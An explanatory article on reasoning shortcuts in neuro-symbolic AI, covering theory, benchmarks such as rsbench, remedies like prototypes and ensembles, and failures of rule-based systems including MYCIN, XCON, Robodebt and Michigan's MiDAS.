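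Suppose the digit adder's extractor gives a probability of 0.5 to the digits 0 and 1, and 0.5 to the digits 0 and 2. The inference layer then gives the sums 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. If the extractor had given either pair a probability of 1, that pair's sum would also have had a probability of 1. Extremality requires that whenever the extractor splits its probability between combinations with different answers, every answer is less probable than it could be if one combination had all the probability. Without this condition, a network might fit the labels perfectly by blending combinations, even on a task with no deterministic shortcuts. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss meet the condition, and Logic Tensor Networks meet it with suitable versions of "and" and "or".

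An extractor can split its probability between combinations that give the same answer and still fit the labels. At the crossing, for example, an extractor that splits its probability between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" still gives "stop" a probability of 1. In a probabilistic system, any two maps that fit the labels can therefore be blended in any proportion, and every blend also fits. Removing the deterministic shortcuts removes these blends too.

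The first condition is the hardest to meet. With complete data and an unrestricted network, a task has no deterministic shortcuts only if every output corresponds to exactly one combination of concepts. The rule y = 2 × a + b on two bits qualifies, since its outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 each identify both bits. For the car to qualify, its labels would have to distinguish "stop for a red light", "stop for a pedestrian" and "stop for both". But these labels already name the concepts, so the engineers would in effect be supplying concept supervision. Most useful rules reduce many situations to a few decisions, which makes shortcuts possible.

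Restricting the network is the other way to meet the condition, and theorists have results for this approach too, including for limited data. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied systems in which one network reads k images one at a time. They require that the rule give a different answer for each digit when all k images show that digit. Addition meets this requirement because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on have different sums, but exclusive-or does not, because 00 and 11 both give 0. A system whose rule does not meet the requirement can produce only correct outputs while misidentifying every concept.

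For rules that pass, the concept error rate is at most proportional to the k-th root of the output error rate, once the output error rate is small. Here k is the number of images in each example. The root appears because some misreadings are certain to cause a wrong output only when they happen in all k images at once. If the network misreads 3 as 5 one time in ten, it misreads both images in a pair of 3s only about one time in a hundred. With pairs, an output error of 1% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 10%. Guaranteeing half the concept error takes at least four times as many training examples for pairs, and at least sixteen times as many for groups of four.

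Without such restrictions, more data may not help at all. Yang and colleagues showed in 2024 that if the rules leave the concepts ambiguous, some extractor produces perfect outputs from arbitrarily bad concepts. A 2025 paper by He and Li added that the concept error that remains with unlimited data depends on how much the maps that fit the labels disagree. If they differ only on a rare combination, the error is small.

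Engineers could in principle check a task for shortcuts before training anything, but Takemura and colleagues proved that confirming a task has none is coNP-complete. Their proof applies to tasks where the intended naming is given, each kind of image gets exactly one name, and no two kinds share a name. A shortcut exists if any wrong naming satisfies all the rules, and a computer can quickly check whether a given naming does. Ruling out every wrong naming is, in the worst case, as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method can do that quickly for every formula.

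Looking for swaps can also miss wrongly understood concepts. Suppose three kinds of image should be named 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require the second name to be one more than the first and the third to be one more than the second, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two names breaks a rule, but naming the images 1, 2 and 0, or 2, 0 and 1, satisfies both rules.

Worst-case hardness has not been the main obstacle so far. The researchers' program took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, the largest of which had 21 concepts. It stopped searching after 10,000 alternatives, a limit it reached on both driving tasks. The researchers had given it only a few examples for those tasks, so the full training data might rule out some of the alternatives. Two of the digit tasks had no shortcuts under the assumption that no two kinds of image share a name. Without that assumption,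 one had two shortcuts and the other had four.

### What a shortcut breaks

A shortcut causes no visible problems while the system performs its original task. According to *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026), the error "surfaces only later", when someone uses the concepts for something else.

The most immediate use of a system's concepts is to explain its decisions. If a self-driving car has learned to report every hazard as a red light, it will stop for a pedestrian and display "red light". The stop is correct, and the display accurately reports the concept from which the inference layer derived it, but there is no red light on the street. A passenger who sees no traffic light could notice the fault, which a black box would not make possible. An investigator who has only the log will conclude that there was a red light.

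The consequences are worse when engineers reuse the extractor with new rules, which is one of the main attractions of a modular system. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the car's extractor in a self-driving ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps out, and the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian. The new rule is right and the inference layer applies it correctly, but the extractor's output is wrong, so the ambulance drives at the pedestrian.

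Of the 26 shortcuts at the crossing, 15 make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation. Another eight hold it at red lights when nobody is on the road. The remaining three do no harm here, because they only confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian and a red light together. All 26 would have scored perfectly on the original task, so the engineers could not have used those scores to tell which kind they had.

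Extending the rules carries a similar risk. In another example from the overview by Marconato and colleagues, engineers add stop signs to the car's concepts, along with a rule that the car must stop for them. In further training, the extractor may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing, which would spread the original confusion to a new concept.

Shortcuts can also undermine formal verification, in which a program proves that a network has some property for all the inputs the proof covers. A regulator might want proof that a car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so the verifiers take a trained extractor, usually from a third party, and translate it into logic along with the car's own network. They then prove that the car stops whenever the extractor outputs "pedestrian". If the extractor has swapped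 "pedestrian" and "red light", they have proved that the car stops for red lights. If it never outputs "pedestrian", the statement is true of every car, even one that never stops. The proof is valid in both cases, but it is about the wrong property. This can happen even when the car's own network is a black box with no shortcut, because the fault is in the extractor.

### When correct answers are enough

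A system that relies on shortcuts can still be useful. Marconato and colleagues stress that shortcuts are not a problem where people only need accurate and rule-compliant outputs. On familiar data, such a system can be just as accurate and compliant as one without shortcuts.

A conveyor belt might have to stop if a parcel is damaged or too heavy. This rule has the same form as the one at the crossing, so the system may well confuse the two faults. If a worker inspects every stopped parcel, the confusion hardly matters. The same is true of a machine that adds two handwritten digits on a form when only the total matters. Even a self-driving car may not need to identify the kind of obstacle in front of it, as long as it stops for every kind and nobody relies on its explanation for stopping.

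However, the data must be familiar in a fairly strict sense. The network that reads every digit five places too far has seen all ten digits, and it gets every kind of sum in its training data right. But given a 0 and a 1, a combination it never trained on, it computes 5 + 6 = 11. The car that trained on every combination of hazards does not have this weakness, and its shortcut stays harmless as long as the rule stays the same. Developers who want to rely on outputs alone therefore need to know which objects appeared in the training data and in which combinations.

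Correct outputs are not enough if a doctor has to tell a patient which finding led to a diagnosis, if a carmaker moves its extractor to a country with different traffic rules, or if engineers build a shield on the extractor. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that shortcuts undermine the safety argument for neuro-symbolic systems altogether. That is too strong for the conveyor belt, where the system does stop when the rule requires it. But the evidence for relying on it there is its record of correct outputs, as it would be for a black box. The readable names of its concepts add no evidence until someone has checked what they stand for.

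## How often concepts go wrong, and what corrects them

Checking what a concept's name stands for requires test images in which a person has labeled the concepts, but most datasets label only the answers. Testing more answers is no substitute, because a system using a shortcut can still get them right. The system's confidence doesn't reveal the shortcut either. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DeepProbLog on a restricted version of digit addition. It got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Its confidence differed from its actual success rate by about 2 percentage points on average for the sums and 69 points for the digits.

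### Measures of concept quality

Once someone has marked the concepts in some images, the simplest measure is concept accuracy, the share of concepts that the extractor gets right. It misleads when a concept is rare. If 50 of 1,000 street images show a pedestrian, an extractor that never reports one is 95% accurate. Most researchers therefore also give the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

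The extractor that never reports a pedestrian has no hits, so its F1 score is 0. One that reports 60 pedestrians, 40 of them real, has 20 false alarms and 10 misses. It scores 80/110, or about 0.73. Averaging the F1 scores of all concepts gives rare concepts the same weight as common ones.

Concept collapse measures how far an extractor merges concepts it should keep apart. It equals 1 − p/m, where m is the number of concept combinations that occur in the test images and p is the number that the extractor reports. At the crossing, an extractor that calls every hazard a red light reports only two of the four combinations, "red light only" and "neither", so its collapse is 0.5. An extractor that swaps the two names reports all four and has a collapse of 0, so a low value doesn't show that the names are right.

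Engineers without marked images can train several systems on the same task and compare the concepts each one outputs, as Marconato and colleagues suggest in their 2026 overview. If the systems all get the answers right but disagree about the concepts, at least one of them has learned a shortcut. Even if they agree, they may all have learned the same shortcut.

Researchers can also examine a task before training a model on it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of tasks prone to shortcuts, and a program called countrss. The program writes a logical formula that requires every training label to come out right, and a solver counts the readings of the concepts that satisfy it.

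With three handwritten bits, the network may assign the three pictures to the three concepts in any of six orders. It may read each bit correctly, flip it, always report 0 or always report 1, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 384 possible readings. If the data contain every combination of bits, six readings fit the rule "all three bits are 1", namely the six orders with every bit read correctly. Under the same conditions, 24 readings fit exclusive-or, because flipping any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. With only one training example, 192 readings fit exclusive-or. Each of these counts includes the intended reading. For larger tasks the program can only estimate the count, and it cannot handle real street images.

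### What rsbench found

Bortolotti and colleagues compared five systems on three tasks. The first, MNIST-EvenOdd, is the version of digit addition that never mixes even digits with odd ones. In the second, Kand-Logic, the system sees small images with three coloured shapes each and must decide whether the images share a pattern, such as three different colours in each. The third is a driving task, SDD-OIA, which uses computer-generated streets. The researchers built it with the same concepts and rules as BDD-OIA, a set of about 23,000 real dashcam images, because they could not rearrange real streets to test systems on new situations.

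Two of the systems, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, received the rules. The third was a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then learns how to combine them into an answer. It needs some concept labels, so the researchers labeled a few of the concepts. The other two were black boxes, one a plain network and the other built on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on captioned pictures. Black boxes don't output concepts, so the researchers used TCAV, which looks for patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to a given concept.

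The table gives the F1 score for the answers, then the F1 score for the concepts, both out of 100.

| System | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 |
| Plain network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 |
| Network built on CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 |

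DeepProbLog got almost every sum right, even though it misread nearly every digit and used only about half of the ten digits. In the driving task, the two rule-based systems' concepts were barely better than those the researchers found inside the plain network, which also chose the right actions more often. Only the bottleneck model scored above 50 on concepts, but its answers were the worst on both harder tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to its last layer, which was too simple to express the rules.

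The black boxes' concept scores need some caution because TCAV adds its own noise. A plain network also doesn't show passengers concepts such as "red light", so a poor concept score doesn't contradict anything it displays. DeepProbLog does display its concepts, and the argument for trusting it depends on them.

The researchers then switched the driving task to the rules for an ambulance. Scores for actions fell from 80 to 62 for DeepProbLog, from 82 to 72 for Logic Tensor Networks, and from 93 to 47 for the plain network, although the plain network's results varied a lot between training runs. The network built on CLIP had the smallest drop, from 90 to 81. Explicit rules limited the drop, but less than pretraining on captioned pictures did.

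The results were similar on real photographs. When Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, it scored 72 on actions and 34 on concepts.

### Labels, tasks and rules

The most direct way to address the problem is to have people mark the concepts in the training images, so that the extractor learns what each name means. This takes a lot of work, since every image in BDD-OIA needs 21 separate judgments. A flexible network can also learn the marked combinations of concepts and misread the rest. In the worst case, someone would have to mark an example of every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts allow about two million. Marconato and colleagues suggest focusing on concepts that would be dangerous to confuse, such as pedestrians and red lights.

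A network needs fewer labels if it processes each object separately, because what it learns about a 4 in one pair of digits applies to every other pair. Separate processing also stops the network from attributing one object's properties to another. In a street scene, however, the extractor loses anything the object detector misses. Separate processing also does not help if the network consistently misreads every object, as the 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd show.

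Training one extractor on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts because its readings must satisfy all the rules, but the result depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. For example, suppose the digit adder trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 also receives a label saying whether the first digit is larger. The network can still satisfy both rules by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

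Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead. They write that only the correct reading then survives, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 also gets both sums and both products right. A third example, a 4 and a 3, rules out this swap. The network would read it as 5 and 2, which gives the right sum, 7, but a product of 10 instead of 12. In this case, the additional task works only with additional data. Every new task also needs its own labels, and there is no established way to find a set of tasks that rules out every shortcut.

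Engineers can also correct concepts by editing the rules, which requires no new labels. Suppose an extractor reports pedestrians as red lights. If engineers add the rule that a light cannot be red and green at once, the extractor will violate that rule whenever a pedestrian appears beside a green light. This works only if the data contain such scenes and someone notices which rule is missing. It cannot help with arithmetic, because the rules of addition are already complete.

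*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026) tested what happens as rules and examples accumulate. Its method stores the rules in a matrix whose entries each represent one statement, such as "these two pictures show a 2 and a 3", so that when a rule is broken, training can correct the particular network output responsible. Training began with four sums, 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If only the digits 0 to 4 are possible, three ways of reading the pictures fit these sums, and the network classified 41% of the digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading, but accuracy rose only to 68%. It reached 99.5% after two more sums, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4, were added. Removing every shortcut from a task therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find the right concepts.

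The new method did not clearly beat the older ones. NeurASP, a system from 2020, classified 97% of the digits correctly after the fifth sum and more than 99% after the seventh. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%, far below the 43% that Marconato and colleagues had measured on their version of the task. Its score may therefore reflect the set-up more than DeepProbLog's design. In the worked example, each rule also specifies the exact digits behind a sum, which comes close to labelling the concepts.

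The same study also replaced all labels for the digit 6 with a rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The model trained with the Semantic Loss satisfied the rule perfectly by never classifying a rotated picture as a 9, and it recognised no 6s. The model trained with the new method recognised 92% of the 6s, but only 42% in a second collection of handwritten digits.

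### Penalties and prototypes

Some remedies need neither concept labels nor new rules. Reconstruction requires the system to redraw its input from the concepts it reported. If it reads both 3 and 5 as 4, the reported concept does not indicate which digit to draw, so training penalises the merger. However, a network that consistently reads every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3 can still redraw both, so reconstruction does not prevent the swap. Redrawing a whole street from 21 yes-or-no concepts is also infeasible. Entropy maximisation requires less computation. It penalises an extractor that uses some concepts much more than others, which also discourages mergers but does not distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

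Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested these remedies against their own, which relies on prototypes. They choose one or more labelled images of each concept, and a network turns every image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of the labelled images of a concept is its prototype. A new image gets its concept from the prototypes nearby:

p(c | x) = exp(−d_c²) / Σ exp(−d²)

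Here d_c is the distance from the image x to the prototype of concept c, and the sum runs over the prototypes of all the competing concepts. If "4" and "9" are the only candidates, and an image has a squared distance of 1 from the prototype for "4" and 3 from the one for "9", the system gives "4" a probability of about 0.88. During training, the rules still push the system towards the right sum, but the distances to the labelled examples also influence every correction. An ordinary network learns from images without concept labels only through the rules.

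The table shows the concept F1 scores on MNIST-EvenOdd, again out of 100.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Entropy maximisation | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| Labels for every 4 and every 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Entropy and labels | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Reconstruction, entropy and labels | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

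Most of the remedies failed on their own, even the laborious step of labelling every 4 and every 9. Combining those labels with entropy maximisation worked very well for two of the systems and poorly for the third. An engineer could hardly have predicted this difference, and would not have noticed the failure without labelled test images. Prototypes worked for all three systems, with ten labelled images in total.

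On Kand-Logic, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 25 to 94. But when Andolfi and Giunchiglia instead pretrained the ordinary extractor on the same labelled examples, along with more than 150 altered copies of them, it reached 91, so most of the gain evidently came from the labels. On MNIST-EvenOdd the same pretraining reached only 55, so the prototypes themselves made a large difference in that task.

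The method also depends on having an example of every concept. DeepProbLog's score dropped to 65 when one concept in Kand-Logic had no example, and to 42 when two had none.

Real street scenes were much harder. With 126 labelled images from BDD-OIA (2,646 separate judgments), collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, but the concept score only rose from 8 to 16, and the variation between runs was as large as that gain. The starting score was also far below the 34 that Marconato and colleagues had measured for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, so results from different papers are not comparable here. One likely reason street scenes are harder is that the theory behind prototypes assumes that images of the same concept lie close together. This is true of pictures of a handwritten 4, but street scenes that contain a pedestrian may have little else in common.

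### Making a system report its doubt

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the concepts it affects. Marconato and colleagues designed an ensemble called bears to do this. It trains several concept extractors in turn, rewarding each one for correct answers and for reporting different concepts from its predecessors. One extractor might call both hazards at the crossing "red light", while another calls both "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives each name a probability of 0.5. The rules allow only one reading of a green light, so both extractors recognise it and the average still gives it a high probability. The passenger can use these probabilities to see which concepts to doubt.

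An ordinary extractor usually cannot represent this kind of doubt, because it assumes that concepts are independent and gives each its own probability. Suppose an image shows a pedestrian, and the labels leave open whether to call the hazard "pedestrian" or "red light". The extractor should then give "pedestrian only" and "red light only" a probability of 0.5 each, and "neither" a probability of 0. But if it gives each concept 0.5 separately, "neither" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability of "stop" drops to 0.75. Training penalises this because the label is "stop". The penalty disappears only when at least one of the two concepts reaches a probability of 1, so training makes the extractor confident even though the labels don't settle which concept is right. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues report a 2025 proof by van Krieken and colleagues that the independence assumption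 has this effect for most rules. An ensemble avoids it because its members can each be certain of different concepts, which leaves their average uncertain.

In the restricted digit task, bears reduced the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts and its success rate from 69 to 37 percentage points. For pairs of digits absent from the training data, the gap fell from 87 to 38, and on BDD-OIA it fell from 84 to 58. Other methods for calibrating neural networks achieved less, but a gap of 58 points is still far too large for the reported confidence to be reliable. Bears also doesn't make the concepts correct, and it needs five to ten extractors, with training time growing with their number. NeSyDM, a system from 2026, replaces the ensemble with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, taking the earlier ones into account. According to the overview, it matches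 or improves on bears.

A system's uncertainty is more useful when it guides which examples get labelled. In a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues gave a system labels for ten red squares, then let it request labels for the objects it was least certain about. With the bears method, it exceeded 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests. Without bears, its requests were no better than random ones, and accuracy levelled off at around 75%.

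### When the rules are learned as well

Experts cannot always write down the rules, so some systems learn them from the same examples as the concepts. This gives them more ways to go wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, by Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, uses the task of deciding whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contains even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs, but no even-odd pairs. A system can fit all of it by reading each digit as 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even-odd pair, it computes −1, which isn't a possible answer. Both its concepts and its rule are wrong, but the errors cancel out on the training pairs. For digits from 0 to 4, the researchers count 64 shortcuts when the rule is given and about 100,000 when the system has to learn it.

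The researchers trained five such systems on every kind of pair. All scored at least 90 out of 100 for their answers, but their concepts scored between 7 and 49. When the researchers fed the correct concepts into the learned rules, the answers were no better than guesses. On ordinary digit addition, which has no shortcuts when the network reads each digit separately, most of the systems learned nearly perfect concepts and rules. This fits the theory well, because the same designs succeed or fail depending on whether the task allows shortcuts.

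On BDD-OIA, a bottleneck model that learned its own rules scored 62 for actions, 43 for concepts and 42 for the rules. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rules, scored 69 for actions and 44 for concepts, so the correct rules hardly improved the concept score.

Most of the usual remedies also failed. Reconstruction and entropy maximisation did not improve results on the parity task. Contrastive learning, which trains the network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of an image and different concepts to different images, reduced collapse but did not produce the right concepts or rules. Bortolotti and colleagues then tested a bottleneck model on the even-odd pairs missing from its training. Without help, it scored 1 out of 100. Examples of the correct rule left the score at 1, and labels for every concept raised it to 40. Using both raised it to 97, but together they gave the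 system nearly everything it was meant to learn.

### Concepts from pretrained models

Large vision and language models can already recognize concepts such as pedestrians, so they don't have to learn them through a rule about stopping. Engineers can prompt such a model to identify the concepts in an image, then pass its output to an ordinary program. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with Scallop and ISED, two systems that train their own concept extractors. The pretrained models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

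The prompted models were more accurate than the trained systems on two of the five tasks, by 39 percentage points for family relationships described in text and by 15 for questions about scenes with geometric objects. The trained systems were more accurate on the other three, by 11 points for sums of five handwritten digits, by 25 for handwritten formulas and by 31 for identifying plants from their leaves. Larger prompted models did better, and the ones tested are several generations old, so their lower scores on these three tasks are weak evidence of what current models can do.

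Stein and colleagues looked at the questions that Scallop, one of the trained systems, got right and the prompted model got wrong. Scallop had the correct concepts in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for geometric scenes and 16% for leaves. In the rest, wrong concepts happened to produce the right answer. The sample is somewhat unfair to Scallop, because it contains only questions that another model got wrong, which are likely to be unusually difficult. The trained systems also lost more accuracy when the researchers added faint noise to the images of handwritten formulas, dropping 21 points while the prompted ones dropped 6.

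A system trained with the rule can learn any reading of the concepts that satisfies the rule, even a wrong one. A prompted model never trains on the rule, so its mistakes are ordinary failures of recognition. These mistakes can still cancel out in a particular image, but nothing pushes the model towards mistakes that cancel out unless engineers fine-tune it on the answers alone.

Starting from a pretrained model is not enough to correct the concepts. The network built on CLIP scored 99 on Kand-Logic, but its concept score was 32, though noise in TCAV may account for part of the gap.

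Better concepts can even reduce accuracy. The program for leaves identifies the species from the leaf's edge, shape and texture, but a photograph often doesn't show all three. Gemini labeled one leaf's edge as smooth, which is how it looked, and got the species wrong. Scallop labeled the edge as finely toothed, though the teeth were hard to see, and got the species right. When Stein and colleagues showed people such leaves, most disagreed with Scallop about the edge and shape, and they disagreed with one another about the texture. Improving the extractor wouldn't solve this, because the rule depends on features that the image doesn't contain.

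## When the rules are wrong, incomplete or out of date

Systems in which people wrote everything, with no neural network involved, make it easy to see how much harm the rules themselves can do.

Rules can cause a system to fail in three ways. A rule can be wrong, as when an engineer writes that a car may pass a red light at walking pace. The rules can omit a situation, such as a ferry ramp in a program written for roads. And a correct rule can be applied to data that don't mean what the engineer assumed, such as a speed in miles per hour instead of kilometres per hour. The engineer has to rewrite the rule about red lights, add one for ferry ramps, and convert the speed.

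### MYCIN and the specialists

Some of the best early evidence for explicit rules comes from MYCIN, a program that Stanford University researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics using rules drawn from the judgment of experienced infectious-disease specialists. An early evaluation was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore ran a blinded evaluation, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

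A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended a treatment based on the same written summaries. Yu and colleagues added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer program had written some of them.

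| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings (out of 80) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable cause (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

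MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings, with just ten patients, so the results support the claim that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. It also avoided unnecessary drugs. The hospital's doctors had covered every treatable cause too, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

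Yu and colleagues credit some of this success to real advantages of explicit rules. A rare disease stays in the program once someone has added it. In one case, a week of headaches before admission was a subtle clue to tuberculosis, and MYCIN applied its rules for such clues every time. The program could also show the reasons for its advice on request, although the raters saw only the prescriptions.

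The test left out much of what makes real cases hard. Doctors had already summarised each patient's case in writing, so MYCIN did not have to extract any concepts from raw data. Every patient also had infectious meningitis. If a patient with a similar headache has a brain tumour, a specialist can realise that the problem may not be an infection, but a rule program can do so only if someone has written rules for that possibility. Researchers call this weakness brittleness. A brittle system performs well inside its domain but can fail badly just outside it, without any sign that it has left the domain.

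Yu and colleagues also attributed MYCIN's success to its developers' frequent updates. In one case the recommended combination of drugs had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals. The program's advice therefore stayed current only as long as somebody kept updating it.

### The cost of keeping XCON up to date

The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) learned how much work that could be. Its program XCON turned customers' orders into complete specifications for computers. A typical machine had about 90 components, including cabinets, drives and cables, and many rules governed which ones could go together. DEC had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job. According to Middlesex University's teaching page *Configuration with R1/XCon*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated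 $25 million a year.

*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language and began writing a successor in it.

Changing one rule of this kind can change when others apply. Each rule applies when its conditions match the half-finished design, and it then alters the design, which determines which rules apply next. Suppose one rule puts a disk controller in the first free slot, and an engineer adds another that puts a new network card in the same slot. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they may produce a machine that can't be built, or one that depends on which rule applies first. With 6,200 rules there are about 19 million pairs. Most of them never interact, but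 an engineer can't tell from reading one rule which others it affects.

Keeping rules up to date is a heavier burden when the domain changes quickly, as a catalogue of computer parts does. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that the developers of Dendral, an early program for working out chemical structures, could build their knowledge directly into its procedures because the knowledge needed to interpret spectral data is fairly static.

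DEC had a good chance of noticing its mistakes because a technician who cannot assemble a machine will complain. But when a government applies rules to people who owe it money, the person who notices a mistake may be unable to prove it.

### Robodebt

In Australia, people who receive unemployment or student benefits report what they earn each fortnight, and the law bases their benefit on their actual income in that fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipients and, where necessary, asked employers for details.

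From 2015 to 2019, a scheme now known as Robodebt replaced most of this work with a formula. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, later investigated it. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which describes the procedure:

1. The department took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office and compared it with what the recipient had declared.
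2. If the figures differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online.
3. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year.
4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit paid, the system recorded a debt, and it could add a 10% penalty.

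Suppose a woman works from July to December and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. In January she stops working, begins a course and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. She correctly reports that she earns nothing. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the formula divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was studying.

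Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$400. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would then reduce it by A$300. Over the 13 fortnights of her course, the system finds an overpayment of A$3,900, and the penalty brings the demand to A$4,290, although she owes nothing. If she goes online and correctly confirms that she earned A$26,000 that year, the system bases the debt on her answer.

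Deanna Amato, who brought one of the court cases that ended the scheme, had worked and studied in the same pattern. Unstable incomes like hers were normal. An expert who analysed government data for the Royal Commission wrote on the policy site Austaxpolicy that, among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. Most of the others had fortnights in which their income differed from their average by more than A$200.

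The formula's main fault was that it misstated the law, which requires actual fortnightly income. Its data could not supply this, because employers did not have to report the dates of a job more precisely than by tax year. When the system failed to match an employer's name, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice. When people did not reply, the system treated them as having failed to disprove the debt, although many letters went to old addresses and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

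The name "fortnightly income" was readable, but the concept was in effect wrongly grounded, because the number behind it was an annual total divided by 26. Officials designed this mismatch, although a neural network can learn a similar one from its training data.

Human review had previously caught this kind of error, and the planned savings depended on removing that review. According to the inquiry's report, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the results of a 2015 pilot implied that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A whistleblower later said that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a recipient or employer had already supplied. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

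### MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake at about the same time. From October 2013 to August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to look for fraud. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) describes how the program flagged a discrepancy, sent a questionnaire, used a logic tree to reach a decision, issued a fraud notice and began to collect the money. The court added that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

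One of its rules averaged a claimant's income over a quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses his job. Spread over 13 weeks, his income becomes $500 a week, so he appears to have worked in secret during every week for which he claimed benefits. According to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return the questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud. Fraud requires intent, and an unreturned questionnaire is very weak evidence of intent.

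The figures for MiDAS's error rate come from different groups of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the state had re-examined some of the fraud findings and found 93% of those wrong. The Associated Press (2017) noted that this figure applies to cases the computer decided alone. The agency's director, Dale (2023), later cited it in a letter to the state's auditor. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) traces another figure in circulation, 92%, to a February 2016 state audit, which found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. But people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so that figure cannot represent all claimants.

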